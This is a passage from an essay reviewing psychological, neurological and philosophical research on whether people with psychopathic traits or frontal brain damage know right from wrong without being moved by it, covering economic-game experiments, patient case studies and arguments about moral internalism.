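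In a first sample of 204 website visitors, people with more psychopathic traits tended to attach much less importance to being caring or fair. The standardised coefficient, which can be read roughly like a correlation, was −0.55. On another questionnaire, they rated moral traits as less important than other people did, but gave similar ratings to traits such as being funny or athletic. In the second sample of 214, the coefficient for moral identity was −0.57, and it was still −0.54 after the researchers accounted for answers to sacrificial dilemmas. They concluded that people with more psychopathic traits tend to have a weaker moral identity, whatever their moral judgments are.

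This conclusion needs a better measure of moral judgment. Someone's opinion about smothering a baby to save a village is weak evidence of whether he knows that theft is wrong. The questionnaires on psychopathic traits and moral identity also overlap, and Glenn and colleagues did not observe behaviour. Their result does suggest that many people with psychopathic traits don't claim to care much about being good when they have little to gain from it.

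### Three explanations of the gap

Suppose a man believes that stealing is wrong but steals a wallet anyway. He may not care about the owner. He may care a little but be unable to resist when he sees the wallet. Or he may ignore what will happen to him later, including prison. People who say that psychopaths don't care usually mean that they don't care about the owner, but the theft fits all three explanations.

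Experiments can separate them because they predict different behaviour in other situations.

| Explanation | Would he keep money that a stranger trusted him to share, if nothing could follow from it? | Would he pay to punish someone for being unfair? | Would he bet badly with his own money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concern for others | Yes | Rarely, unless he gained by it | No |
| Poor control of impulses | Sometimes, especially if rushed | Yes, when angry | Yes, by deciding too fast |
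| Indifference to his own future | No more than anyone else | No more than anyone else | Yes, even with time to think |

### Sharing money

In *Psychopathy and Economic Behavior Among Prison Inmates*, Balafoutas, García-Gallego and colleagues (2021) ran several games with 176 men in two Greek prisons and paid their winnings into their prison accounts. In the trust game, the first player can end the game with €10 for each player or trust the second player, which doubles the total to €40. The second player then either splits the money equally or keeps €35 and leaves the first player €5.

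The second player's decision is close to a pure measure of concern for others. He takes no risk and can think as long as he likes, and his partner never learns who he is. He is therefore unlikely to keep the €35 out of haste or disregard for the future. The men who kept it averaged 41 on the callous part of the Levenson scale, which runs from 16 to 64, while those who shared averaged 33. The two groups differed little on the impulsive part.

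Of the experiments with offenders described here, this one best separates lack of concern from the other two explanations. But only 13 of the men with callousness scores kept the money, and Balafoutas and colleagues did not test whether callousness mattered significantly more than impulsiveness.

Their other games are harder to interpret. In a prisoner's dilemma, where two players do well if both cooperate but each does better by betraying the other, the men who refused to cooperate had higher scores on both parts of the scale, but they may have refused because they expected betrayal. In a corruption game, "officials" who chose the firm offering the larger bribe had much higher scores than those who chose the better project. This comparison is unreliable, however, because the second group's average callousness score was 15.7, below the lowest possible score of 16. The researchers may have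 counted unanswered questions as zero.

In *Fairness norm violations in anti-social psychopathic offenders in a repeated trust game*, violent offenders played several rounds, with different results. Unfairness was associated with the PCL-R factor for an unstable and antisocial way of life, but the unfair men were not clearly maximising their profits. In a repeated game, a partner who feels cheated can stop handing over money, so a selfish player with some foresight has a reason to be fair. Unfairness that doesn't increase profit looks more like poor control, or disregard for the later rounds, than calculation. Both studies could be right if callous men take money when it is safe to do so, while impulsive men take it regardless of the risk.

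*Psychopathic traits are related to diminished guilt aversion and reduced trustworthiness* describes a more direct attempt to separate knowing from caring, in people outside the criminal justice system. Guilt aversion is the wish to avoid feeling guilty about disappointing someone. In a simple economic model of it, a player tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

money kept − *g* × (what the partner expects − what the partner gets)

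The bracketed term is zero if the partner gets at least what he expects, and *g* is how much the player minds falling short. Suppose the partner expects €20. If *g* is 1.5, each euro the player withholds gains him €1 but causes guilt equivalent to losing €1.50, so he returns €20. If *g* is 0.5, he returns nothing, even if he knows exactly what his partner expects.

In the study, people with more psychopathic traits understood others' expectations well enough but gave them less weight. They also reported less guilt when they imagined acting differently. These are measurable signs that they "know but don't care," and the second is one of the few results here about guilt. But knowing what a partner expects differs from judging that one ought to provide it, and none of the participants came from an offender sample.

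### A chance to cheat

Abe, Greene and Kiehl (2018), in *Reduced engagement of the anterior cingulate cortex in the dishonest decision-making*, gave 67 male prisoners opportunities to cheat inside a scanner. Each man predicted computerized coin tosses, reported whether he had been right, and earned money for correct predictions. Researchers cannot tell whether any single report is a lie, but an improbably high score suggests cheating. An honest player has about a 1 in 300 chance of getting at least 35 out of 50 tosses right.

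Abe and colleagues had expected men with higher PCL-R scores to cheat more. Cheating was common, but how often the men cheated was unrelated to their scores. High scorers did lie faster, and their anterior cingulate cortex was less active when they made dishonest decisions. The researchers think these men felt less conflict about lying. Kyoto University (2019) calls all 67 men psychopaths in its press release, although their scores ranged from low to high, and the comparison depends on that range.

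If this interpretation is right, psychopathy affected how much the lying troubled the men but not how often they lied. That fits the claim that people with psychopathic traits don't care, but it counts against the idea that not caring explains their conduct, since men with low scores lied about as often. With 67 men, though, the study had a good chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.34 or larger.

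A lack of conflict is also ambiguous, because it can accompany either a very weak conscience or a very effective one. A man who saw nothing wrong with taking a researcher's money would feel little conflict about it, and he would not be acting against his judgment. *Patterns of neural activity associated with honest and dishonest moral decisions*, an earlier study that used the same task, found that people who behaved honestly showed no extra activity in regions involved in self-control when they passed up a chance to cheat, so apparently they weren't resisting temptation.

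The task, a coin toss against a computer, has no obvious victim. Abe told the journalist Eric Dolan (2018), in *New neuroimaging research helps explain why psychopaths lie effortlessly*, that the "highly reduced interpersonal context" was a major limitation. If psychopathic men differ from other prisoners mainly in their concern for victims, the task is poorly suited to detecting that difference.

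### Paying to punish unfairness

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. If he refuses, neither gets anything. Someone who refuses a low offer gives up money to punish the person who made it, so he has presumably noticed that the offer was unfair.

In *Unfair offers, unfair offenders?*, Radke, Brazil and colleagues (2013) offered two coins out of ten to 18 psychopathic offenders, 14 other offenders and 18 healthy men. Participants could see what the proposer might have offered instead. Healthy men refused the two coins 72% of the time when the alternative was an equal split, but only 29% of the time when the alternative was to give them nothing. Psychopathic offenders refused 61% and 44% of the time, respectively. The other offenders did not adjust their answers significantly to the alternative.

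Radke and colleagues stress that the psychopathic men behaved much like the healthy ones. Both groups adjusted in the same direction, but the psychopathic men did so by 17 percentage points and the healthy men by 44. Earlier results that the researchers summarise are less consistent. Students with more psychopathic traits refused fewer unfair offers than other students, while psychopathic prisoners with little anxiety refused more. Koenigs and colleagues, who tested those prisoners, attributed the refusals to poor control of anger, but their study included only six such men. People can also resent being cheated without caring about others, as a thief may when someone steals from him.

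Dolan (2025) reports in *Psychopathic individuals recognize unfairness but are less likely to punish it* that Zhuo Yang and colleagues also studied punishment on other people's behalf. In a survey of more than 13,800 adults in China, those with more psychopathic traits said they were less likely to act against a wrongdoer, especially when they were only bystanders. The researchers then had 93 students play games in which they could punish someone who had divided resources unfairly. Punishing was sometimes free and sometimes cost them money.

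Students with more psychopathic traits punished unfairness as often and as harshly as other students when punishment was free, but punished less when it cost them money. The unfairness was present in both conditions, so failure to notice it cannot easily explain the difference. Poor control of anger would predict more punishment, even when the student could hardly afford it. Among the studies of people outside prison, this one best separates self-interest from impulsiveness.

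It is less clear that these students lacked a moral motive that the others had. Many decent people would not pay to punish a stranger, and someone may punish for free because he enjoys it. The survey also conflicts with the experiment, since people with more psychopathic traits said they would punish less even when it cost nothing. Dolan adds that they were more sensitive than others to unfairness towards themselves, so perhaps they understand fairness mainly as something other people owe them.

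### Bad choices for oneself

Psychopathic people often do badly even when only their own interests are at stake, which we would not expect if they simply put themselves first. In *Cool and Hot Executive Function Impairments in Violent Offenders*, violent offenders bet points at odds they could see. Like non-offenders, they took longer to decide as the odds became less favourable, so they seem to have noticed the risk. But they made poorer decisions than the non-offenders and tended to adjust their bets less. Haste does not explain this, because they were no more impulsive.

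Lack of concern for others does not explain the failure either, because nobody else stood to lose. Indifference to one's own future is a better explanation, though points in a game are a poor measure of it. A choice between €10 today and €20 next month would be a better test. The failure was not specific to psychopathy. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Decision-Making in Offender Populations* notes that the 17 offenders with psychopathy and the 28 without it made similar decisions.

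*Counterfactual thinking in psychiatric and neurological diseases* describes a gambling study in which psychopathy did not reduce people's regret over bad outcomes, but the prospect of regret did not influence their choices. If this result holds up, some people with psychopathic traits know they will regret a loss, and do regret it, but don't take that into account when they choose. Their failure to act on what they know would then extend beyond moral decisions.

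People with psychopathic traits may also know less about right and wrong than is often assumed. In *Psychopaths Are Impaired in Social Exchange and Precautionary Reasoning*, prisoners had to decide what to check to see whether someone had broken a rule. If the rule is that anyone who borrows a van must refill the tank, one should check whether a borrower refilled it and whether a person who left it empty had borrowed the van, but there is no need to check a person who left it full. Psychopathic prisoners did worse than matched prisoners on rules about cheating and about avoiding danger. Someone could therefore agree that cheating is wrong and still be slow to recognise it.

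### Who took part and what they could lose

Most of the clearer results come from people living ordinary lives, and Tassy and colleagues' sample included only 11 men. As with the pooled research on moral judgment, these results may not hold for people with very high PCL-R scores.

Studying prisoners solves that problem but creates another, because courts select prisoners for their conduct. Suppose half of callous men and a tenth of other men would cheat in Abe and colleagues' task, but nearly all prisoners would. Callous and other prisoners would then cheat about equally often, even though callousness makes a large difference outside prison. A null result among prisoners is therefore weak evidence that psychopathy doesn't affect honesty in general.

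Prisoners may also behave better than usual when researchers are watching. Balafoutas and colleagues had the impression that some men doubted that the researchers were independent of the prison authorities. If the most manipulative men shared money to make a good impression, the true relationship between callousness and sharing would be stronger than the one observed. The sums were also small, at most €35 in the trust game and about €5 in Radke and colleagues' experiment. A man who shares €40 with a stranger because he gives up little by doing so might still rob the same stranger of €4,000.

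Researchers would also need each person's own opinion of the act, which most of these experiments did not record. *Social preferences and psychopathy in a sample of male prisoners* comes closer. In that study, 35 men made choices about money and rated how fair various offers were. Their PCL-R scores were unrelated to their choices, though a study this small could easily miss a moderate relationship. Most of the men thought it extremely unfair for someone to keep everything and offer them nothing. Two rated it perfectly fair, explaining that the money belonged to the other person, who could do what he liked with it. If either of these two kept all of his own money, he would be doing what he thought he was entitled to do.

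## Case studies of brain damage and dementia

Researchers rarely know what a psychopathic offender was like before he became callous, because his traits usually go back to childhood. But when a brain injury changes a patient's character, they can compare him with how he was before. If he loses much of his emotional response but still makes the same moral judgments, adults can probably tell right from wrong without much emotion.

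### Phineas Gage

In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through the head of Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman, and destroyed much of his left frontal lobe. Gage survived, but his doctor, John Harlow, reported that he had changed from a capable and well-balanced man into one who was rude, impatient and unable to stick to a plan, and that his friends thought he was "no longer Gage".

*The neurobiology of moral sense*, a review of brain research, treats Gage's case as unequivocal proof that moral judgment requires particular brain systems. That claim goes far beyond the evidence, because nobody tested Gage's moral judgment. When the historian Malcolm Macmillan looked for original material on the case in the 1970s, he found alarmingly little (Kean, 2014).

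Macmillan's findings don't fit the usual story of a man ruined for life. Gage never got his job as foreman back, but he worked at a livery stable for about 18 months and then drove stagecoaches in Chile for years, according to the British Psychological Society's *Phineas Gage*. He worked on a farm after joining his family in California, and BrightBytes' *More About Phineas Gage, especially after the accident* dates his restless changes of employer to the epileptic seizures that began in February 1860, three months before he died. Macmillan argues in the University of Akron's *Psychosocial Adaptation* that Gage did not remain impulsive and uninhibited. Many students never hear this. The psychologist Richard Griggs checked 23 recent textbooks and found distortions, omissions or mistakes in most of them, according to the British Psychological Society's *What the textbooks don't tell you about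 Phineas Gage*.

Gage's case therefore supports only the claim that frontal damage can change how someone treats other people, perhaps for a few years. To learn what such a person still knows about right and wrong, psychologists needed a patient they could test.

### Patient EVR

EVR was a successful accountant with a family when, at 35, he had an operation for a tumour pressing on his frontal lobes. The surgeons also removed damaged tissue on both sides, mainly from the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, above the eyes). The neurologists Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described his case in 1985.

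After the operation, the patient's IQ was still well above average, and his memory and language were intact. Yet he put his savings into a business with a man his family had warned him about, and went bankrupt. Employers dismissed him for lateness and disorganisation. His wife divorced him, and he soon remarried against his relatives' advice, then divorced again. He could spend hours choosing a restaurant, comparing menus and seating and driving past each one to see how busy it was.

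EVR still appeared to understand how people ought to behave. In *Preserved access and processing of social knowledge* (1991), Jeffrey Saver and Damasio asked him to think of ways to handle awkward social situations, predict the consequences of various actions and work out how to achieve social goals, and he did at least as well as healthy people. On Kohlberg's dilemmas he scored between the conventional and postconventional levels, which is good for an adult. After listing plenty of sensible options on one test, he remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do.

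His emotional reactions were abnormal. In 1990, Damasio and two colleagues showed disturbing or erotic pictures to EVR and four other patients with similar damage. Healthy people sweat slightly at such pictures. The patients hardly did when they simply looked, although a sudden loud noise still made them sweat. Damasio's explanation, the *somatic marker hypothesis*, is that bodily reactions learned from experience mark some options as bad before we have reasoned about them. On this account, EVR lacked the reactions that would have helped him stop comparing restaurants and avoid the business partner.

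Damasio's group tested the idea with a card game. Two decks pay $100 a card and two pay $50, but all four contain occasional penalties. Ten cards from a high-paying deck bring in $1,000 and cost $1,250 in penalties, a net loss of $250. Ten from a low-paying deck bring in $500 and cost $250, a net gain of $250. Healthy players gradually moved to the low-paying decks and began to sweat before reaching for a high-paying one. Patients with ventromedial damage did neither, and some kept choosing the high-paying decks even after working out that they were the bad ones.

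This looks like knowing without caring, although the game doesn't affect anyone else's welfare. A less emotional explanation is that the patients may have trouble revising what they have learned about rewards, which would also lead to bad business decisions. The bad decks pay well at first, so players have to unlearn an early preference. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards in 2005 so that the losses came early, patients with ventromedial damage did as well as healthy people.

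EVR is still the best single example of someone who reasons well about moral problems while reacting weakly to disturbing things. The philosopher Adina Roskies has used patients like him to argue against motivational internalism. However, his case doesn't clearly show moral judgment without emotion. The patients did sweat when Damasio's group asked them to describe the pictures and comment on them, much as Meffert's psychopathic men showed more brain activity when asked to empathize. Asking EVR about a moral dilemma also directs his attention, and may prompt the emotion he is supposed to lack.

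Damasio's group called his condition acquired sociopathy, but he was not much like a psychopath. He was not violent and did not swindle people, and his decisions harmed him more than anyone else.

### Dilemmas after damage in adulthood

Kohlberg's scheme scores the reasons people give for their moral judgments, so EVR's good result does not show whether he and similar patients reach the usual judgments. In 2007, Michael Koenigs and colleagues tested this by giving 50 scenarios to six patients who had suffered ventromedial damage on both sides of the brain as adults, to patients with damage elsewhere and to healthy people. The six had normal intelligence and knew the usual social and moral norms, but they reacted weakly to emotionally charged pictures and showed much less empathy, guilt and embarrassment than normal.

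The patients answered like everyone else when the scenario had no moral content or the harm was impersonal. They also agreed that one should not kill a newborn baby just because it is unwanted. They differed only in being clearly more willing to personally do terrible harm to one person to save several, for example by smothering a crying baby so that soldiers don't find and kill a group of villagers.

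A person with little guilt or empathy can apparently still give the ordinary answer when it is obvious. Emotion seems to matter when a rule against harm conflicts with a good reason to break it. This is a smaller role than many sentimentalists would give emotion. However, as with the prisoners, Koenigs and colleagues asked participants whether they would do something, not whether it was wrong.

Later studies mostly agree. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists ten studies that found more utilitarian answers in patients with ventromedial damage, other frontal injuries or frontotemporal dementia, although several drew on the same Iowa patient registry. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* describes a study in which healthy people who sweated more at a dilemma were less likely to endorse the harm, while the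 patients endorsed it without sweating beforehand. Not all brain damage has this effect. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, which is essential for memory, approved of sacrificing someone less often than healthy people did and were more aroused by the dilemmas.

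Patients with ventromedial damage reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game more often than other people do, apparently out of anger. If the damage removed emotion and left only cold calculation, they should accept any offer above zero. *The role of social cognition in decision making* concludes that weaker emotion alone can't explain the patients' behavior, and adds that the games involve real money while the dilemmas are imaginary. It seems that such damage can blunt guilt and pity while leaving irritation less controlled.

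*Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of such cases, reports that the patients also have trouble taking intentions into account and judge mainly by outcomes. If a woman tries to poison her friend but the powder turns out to be sugar, they tend to think she did little wrong. The psychopathic participants in Young and colleagues' study did almost the opposite, judging a harmful accident leniently because the intention was innocent. The two groups may therefore reach their "utilitarian" answers to the footbridge dilemma in different ways.

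### Damage in infancy

All of these patients had grown up with a working ventromedial cortex. In 1999 Steven Anderson, Damasio and colleagues described two young adults, a woman and a man, who had not. The woman was run over by a vehicle when she was 15 months old, and the man had a frontal tumour removed when he was three months old. Both seemed to recover completely and grew up in stable middle-class homes with siblings who turned out fine.

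Their behaviour was much worse than EVR's. The woman stole from her family and from shops, lied constantly and attacked people. She had a baby at 18 and dangerously neglected it. The man stole, lied, got into fights and took no responsibility for a child he fathered. Neither showed much guilt, and punishment made little difference to them. Both had normal intelligence.

| | EVR | The two patients injured in infancy |
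|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Well above average | Normal |
| Bodily warning before a bad choice | Weak | Weak |
| Finding solutions to social problems | Normal or better | Poor |
| Kohlberg's dilemmas | Between conventional and postconventional | Preconventional |
| Conduct | Disorganised, mostly self-defeating | Stealing, lying and violence |

On Kohlberg's dilemmas, the two young adults argued mainly from the risk of punishment, as a child of about ten might. EVR had learned to reason about morality before his operation and could still do so afterwards, whereas the two young adults apparently never learned. The contrast suggests that people need emotion more to acquire moral knowledge than to keep it. Similarly, an accomplished pianist who goes deaf can still play, but a child born deaf would have great difficulty learning the piano in the usual way. Blair's account of how children learn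 moral rules would predict a similar pattern for moral knowledge.

Two cases are weak evidence for this. If only one in four children with such injuries grew up to reason at a preconventional level, two children picked at random would both do so about 6% of the time, which is unlikely but possible. These two also weren't picked at random. They came to a clinic because their behaviour was out of control, and a child who had the same injury but became a considerate adult would have had no reason to go.

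The injury could also have led to the low score in more than one way. The ventromedial cortex helps people learn from all sorts of consequences, so the damage may have impaired learning in general rather than a specifically emotional way of learning morality. Or the injury may have caused the bad behaviour directly, and years of expulsions and lost friendships then deprived the two patients of the conversations in which teenagers learn to argue about right and wrong. Both may also have known that stealing is wrong, whatever reasons they gave.

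In 2014, Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues strengthened the case in *Arrested development*, with a larger though still small group of people who had suffered ventromedial damage while growing up. These patients were more likely than others to approve of breaking a moral rule, or physically hurting someone, for their own benefit. Patients injured as adults rejected such acts, as people normally do. People with psychopathy answered like those injured early, which makes early damage look like a better model of psychopathy than EVR's case. This comparison is more informative than the one with Anderson's pair because it covers moral verdicts as well as reasons, but these patients too came to researchers through clinics.

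### Patients who turned to crime

Neurologists have also linked crime to brain damage outside the ventromedial region. Charles Whitman, who killed 16 people in Texas in 1966, left a note asking for an autopsy to find out what was wrong with him. The autopsy revealed a tumour pressing on his amygdala. According to *Forensic neuropathology* (2026), most experts involved said that nobody could establish whether the tumour was connected to the killings.

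Darby, Horn and colleagues (2017), in *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior*, searched published case reports and found 17 patients in whom the timing of the brain damage and the crimes was clearer. Fifteen had no record of crime before the damage, and two stopped offending after treatment. Twelve had committed violent crimes such as assault, rape or murder. No single region was damaged in all 17 patients, and in at least seven the damage did not reach the ventromedial or neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex.

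Darby and colleagues thought the damaged locations might nonetheless belong to one network. They used brain scans of 1,000 healthy people at rest to find which other regions became more or less active in step with each location. All 17 locations were connected in this way to the orbitofrontal cortex and the front of the temporal lobes. As a group, they were also connected to regions that are active when healthy people make moral decisions, weigh up rewards or think about other minds, but not to regions linked with empathy or self-control. Another 23 cases, in which the timing was less certain, showed almost the same pattern of connections.

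The missing link with empathy seems to count against the idea that these patients offended because they stopped feeling for others. But Darby and colleagues never tested the patients, and they say that nobody knows whether the patients' moral decisions were abnormal. A map of which regions work together in healthy brains does not measure what each patient felt about his victim.

Van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026) have since questioned the mapping method as well, in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*. They point out that it amounts to averaging rows from one big table of connections. If the injuries are scattered, the average of even ten rows begins to resemble the average of the whole table, whatever symptoms the patients had. If the injuries are clustered, the map mostly reflects the network around the cluster. More than half of Darby and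 colleagues' 17 patients had damage in the medial frontal or orbitofrontal area, so their map may partly reflect where the injuries were.

Michael Fox and a colleague reply that proper comparisons with other conditions deal with this problem. Fox helped develop the method and worked on the crime study. Darby and colleagues made such a comparison, using 63 injuries that had caused other symptoms. Van den Heuvel doubts that such tests can help, and another neuroscientist told Askham (2026), in *'Overdue' debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, that the truth is somewhere in between. *The origins of evil*, an earlier reanalysis of the same 17 injuries by a different method, found only weak overlap between them. *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression finds two distinct network injury* (Miller, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a ventromedial network in many people who became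 aggressive after brain damage, but it used the disputed method, and 29 of its 61 patients came from the crime study. For now, the idea of a single "criminal" network seems shaky to me, but there is little doubt that some people begin offending after frontal or temporal damage.

Most people with such damage never commit violence or other crimes. Darby and colleagues cite figures of about 9% for violence or crime after traumatic brain injury and 14% after frontal injury. These percentages don't show how much of the offending the injury caused, since some of those people would have offended anyway. Case reports exaggerate the connection further because, as an expert told the Science Media Centre, doctors tend to publish only when they find one.

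### Harm aversion in dementia

Darby and colleagues report that a much higher proportion of people with frontotemporal dementia offend, up to 57%, although this includes shoplifting and traffic violations. The disease gradually destroys the frontal and temporal lobes, and the first sign of its *behavioural variant* is often a change of character. Someone who has been kind for 60 years may start to steal, make cruel remarks and lose interest in a sick spouse. Researchers can test these patients directly instead of searching for them in old case reports.

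Phan, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy in dementia*, tested 23 patients with this variant and 20 with Alzheimer's disease, which usually affects memory before character. Each patient made 82 choices between more money with more electric shocks and less money with fewer shocks. The patient always got the money, but the shocks were sometimes for the patient and sometimes for another person. The researchers assumed that people value the more profitable option according to this formula:

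Δ*V* = (1 − *κ*)Δ*m* − *κ*Δ*s*

Here Δ*m* is the extra money, Δ*s* is the number of extra shocks and *κ*, which runs from 0 to 1, is how much the person minds the shocks. The person takes the money if Δ*V* is above zero, which happens when the extra money is more than *κ*/(1 − *κ*) per extra shock. In dollars, that threshold is $1 per shock for someone with a *κ* of 0.5, $4 for someone with 0.8 and 25 cents for someone with 0.2.

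The frontotemporal patients' *κ* for shocks to another person was 0.33 lower than that of the Alzheimer's patients, after adjusting for age, sex and general cognitive decline. A drop in *κ* from 0.6 to 0.27, for example, would lower the price of a shock from $1.50 to about 37 cents. The two groups scored about the same on a general test of cognition, so greater confusion among the frontotemporal patients does not explain the difference.

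Relatives or others who knew the patients rated them on the Levenson psychopathy scale. Across both groups, patients who minded less about shocking someone else came across as more callous and self-centred, had less concern for others' feelings and broke more rules. They also had a thinner right ventromedial and orbitofrontal cortex. Such correlations can arise merely because one disease causes all of these changes, but the link with callousness also held among the frontotemporal patients alone.

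The study comes closer than most to measuring caring, because a patient has to put a price on someone else's pain. But no one received any shocks, and the patients knew this, so some may have treated the task as an arithmetic problem. The sample was small, the researchers tested many relationships, and nobody had measured the patients' harm aversion before they fell ill.

The frontotemporal patients also minded shocks to *themselves* less, by nearly the same amount (0.32). Phan and colleagues found stronger evidence linking callousness and rule-breaking to indifference to other people's shocks than to indifference to one's own, but when they compared the two relationships directly, the difference was not significant. The disease may weaken patients' reactions to the prospect of anything unpleasant, and callousness may be one result. EVR's decisions, which mainly hurt himself, would also fit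 this explanation.

However, patients who were less bothered by hurting someone were not more aggressive, and this is where the resemblance to psychopathy is weakest. Phan and colleagues suggest that aggression in dementia has more to do with irritability. Blair has similarly argued that orbitofrontal damage mostly leads to outbursts when patients feel frustrated or threatened, whereas psychopathic offenders also use violence deliberately to get what they want. A man with dementia who shoplifts in front of the cashier probably no longer cares about the shop or about getting caught, but Brad, the prisoner who abducted a woman and left her for dead, cared enough about his own future to try to leave no witness.

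## What philosophers argue from psychopathy about emotion, reason and motivation

Philosophers have used people like Brad and EVR to argue for two conclusions. One is that a person can judge an act wrong without any motive to avoid it, so internalism is false. The other is that moral judgment depends on emotion, so rationalism is false. Both conclusions could be true, but the usual arguments for them are hard to combine, because the first assumes that people with psychopathy make genuine moral judgments and the second assumes that they make them badly or not at all.

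### Why anyone would be an internalist

Internalism is consistent with the fact that people do things they believe are wrong every day, because internalists claim only that a sincere moral judgment brings some motivation. A stronger desire can outweigh that motivation, and most internalists add that depression or weakness of will can defeat it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes the philosopher Michael Smith's well-known argument for the view. Suppose Jones protests outside an abortion clinic because she thinks abortion is wrong, and a friend convinces her that it is permissible. We would expect her to stop protesting. When people change their moral opinions, their inclinations usually change too, and Smith thinks this is because motivation comes from the judgment itself.

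An externalist can reply that Jones wants to do the right thing, whatever it turns out to be, and has changed her mind about what that is. Smith objects that good people care directly about others, and that caring only about rightness is a kind of fetish. Sigrun Svavarsdottir, an externalist, answers that the two concerns are compatible. A man might first visit a sick neighbour because he wants to be a decent person, and later because he wants her to feel better.

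Externalists hold that moral judgments move people because of desires that most people happen to have. David Brink's example is sympathy, which could be deep and widespread in human psychology without being universal. People with psychopathy might lack it, which is why the condition interests externalists.

### Judging without being moved

The argument from psychopathy against internalism has three premises.

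1. Some people with psychopathy sincerely judge that certain acts are wrong.
2. These people have no motivation at all to avoid those acts.
3. If internalism is true, nobody can sincerely judge an act wrong without having some motivation to avoid it.
4. Therefore, internalism is false.

The conclusion follows only if premises 1 and 2 are true of the same person and the same act. Group studies can't establish this. If half of the men with high PCL-R scores made sincere moral judgments and half had no moral motivation, there might be no one in both halves.

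Premise 2 is harder to support than it looks, because having no motivation at all is a much stronger claim than having too little. A man who robs a shop may have felt slightly reluctant but wanted the money more. The experiments on choices suggest weak motivation rather than none. Students with more psychopathic traits punished unfairness as much as other students when punishing was free, but less when it cost them money. People with a weak moral motive would behave this way, and internalism allows for weak motives.

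A better test would give the person nothing to gain by causing harm. Suppose a man can press either of two buttons for the same reward, but one of them also gives a stranger a painful shock. If he has any motivation to avoid hurting her, he should tend to press the other button. If he judges that the shock would be wrong and still chooses at random, that would be some evidence that premise 2 is true of him. Avoiding the shock would be harder to interpret, because a prisoner might do so only to improve his chances of parole. None of the experiments described earlier offered this choice.

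### "Wrong" in inverted commas

Most internalists deny premise 1 instead. The English philosopher R. M. Hare (not the Robert Hare who devised the checklist) pointed out that people can use moral words to report other people's standards. For example, an unrepentant criminal who wants a shorter sentence may tell the judge that he knows what he did was "wrong", meaning that it was the sort of thing the judge calls wrong. Hare called this the inverted-commas use. On this view, an apparent amoralist either uses moral words this way or doesn't fully understand them.

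Smith compares the amoralist to a person blind from birth who uses a machine that lets her name colours correctly. It is at least debatable whether she really knows what "red" means. Cleckley similarly called his patients colour-blind to moral values.

Some of the findings fit this reply. The psychopathic men Blair studied seldom mentioned the victim when they explained why an act was bad. The prisoners who sorted acts correctly in the forced-choice task needed to know only how other people would sort them. Brad's maxims about compassion also sound like things he had heard.

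However, the reply may make internalism impossible to refute. If the only evidence that a man doesn't really think stealing is wrong is his lack of motivation to avoid it, internalists have assumed what they set out to prove. They need evidence of insincerity that doesn't depend on motivation.

Someone who uses "wrong" to mean "what people call wrong" can't sensibly say that most people are mistaken about what is wrong. A researcher could therefore ask psychopathic prisoners whether their society permits anything that is really wrong, or condemns anything that is really fine, and why. If a prisoner gave a coherent answer and stuck to it when he had nothing to gain, it would be hard to argue that he was only reporting other people's opinions.

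The reply is also unconvincing for people who used to care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who spends 20 years helping the sick and poor because she thinks she ought to. She then decides she has done enough and loses all motivation to continue, but still thinks she ought to. She isn't depressed, and it would be strange if the meaning of "ought" had suddenly changed for her.

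Ordinary opinion doesn't settle whether internalism is true. In one study, people read about a man who smokes marijuana without guilt and doesn't mind when others do, but says that it is morally wrong. Most answered that he doesn't really think it is wrong. The philosopher Jesse Prinz cites this in support of internalism. But when Shaun Nichols asked students in 2002 about a psychopathic killer who says he knows that hurting people is wrong and doesn't care, most thought the killer understood that it was wrong. Perhaps people distinguish understanding that an act is wrong from really thinking it is. Either way, such surveys show how people use moral words, and most people could be mistaken about what a moral judgment is.

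### Weaker forms of internalism

Internalists can also give up premise 3 and defend a more modest view. Several versions exist, and psychopathy bears on them differently.

| Version | When a moral judgment must come with motivation | Would a psychopath with no moral motivation refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | Always | Yes |
| Smith's | When the person is practically rational | Only if he is practically rational |
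| James Dreier's | When the person is psychologically normal | No, because he isn't |
| Deferred | Always, but a related judgment, such as an earlier one, may be the one that motivates | Only if no related judgment ever moved him |
| Communal | When judgments of that kind motivate people in the person's community | No, unless his whole community is like him |

The deferred version of internalism can explain the retired aid worker, since her earlier judgments did move her, but it has more trouble with someone who has been callous since early childhood. The communal version can explain both, but it allows that someone could make moral judgments all his life without ever being moved by them. An externalist would hardly disagree with that. Each exception internalists allow narrows their disagreement with externalists.

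So psychopathy most threatens the unconditional version of internalism, which few contemporary internalists hold. Smith's is the most interesting of the other versions because it makes the dispute depend on whether people with psychopathy are practically rational, a question that is also central to the argument against rationalism.

### Roskies's argument from brain damage

In 2003, Adina Roskies argued that patients with ventromedial damage, such as EVR, are better counterexamples than psychopaths. EVR led a normal life until his operation, so he had presumably meant the same by "wrong" as everybody else, and he could still reason well about morality afterwards. It would be odd to say he had lost the concept of wrongness or started using the word in inverted commas. Yet he and similar patients hardly sweated at disturbing pictures, which Roskies took as evidence that they lacked the usual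 motivation.

She also posed a dilemma for internalists. If they say that moral judgments motivate everyone who is practically rational, and "practically rational" just means wanting to do what one judges best, their view is true by definition and reveals nothing special about morality. If they make a stronger claim, the patients are counterexamples. Smith can partly avoid the first problem because he defines rationality separately, by what we would want if we were fully informed and thinking clearly. But he then has to show that someone like EVR falls short of that standard.

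Critics have disputed almost every step of this argument. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine argue that the patients may lack moral concepts, may use moral words only to report what others consider right or wrong, or may be morally motivated after all. Michael Cholbi doubts that the patients hold the moral beliefs they express. Philip Gerrans and Kennett argue that only someone who can plan his life can make a genuine moral judgment, and that these patients can no longer do so properly.

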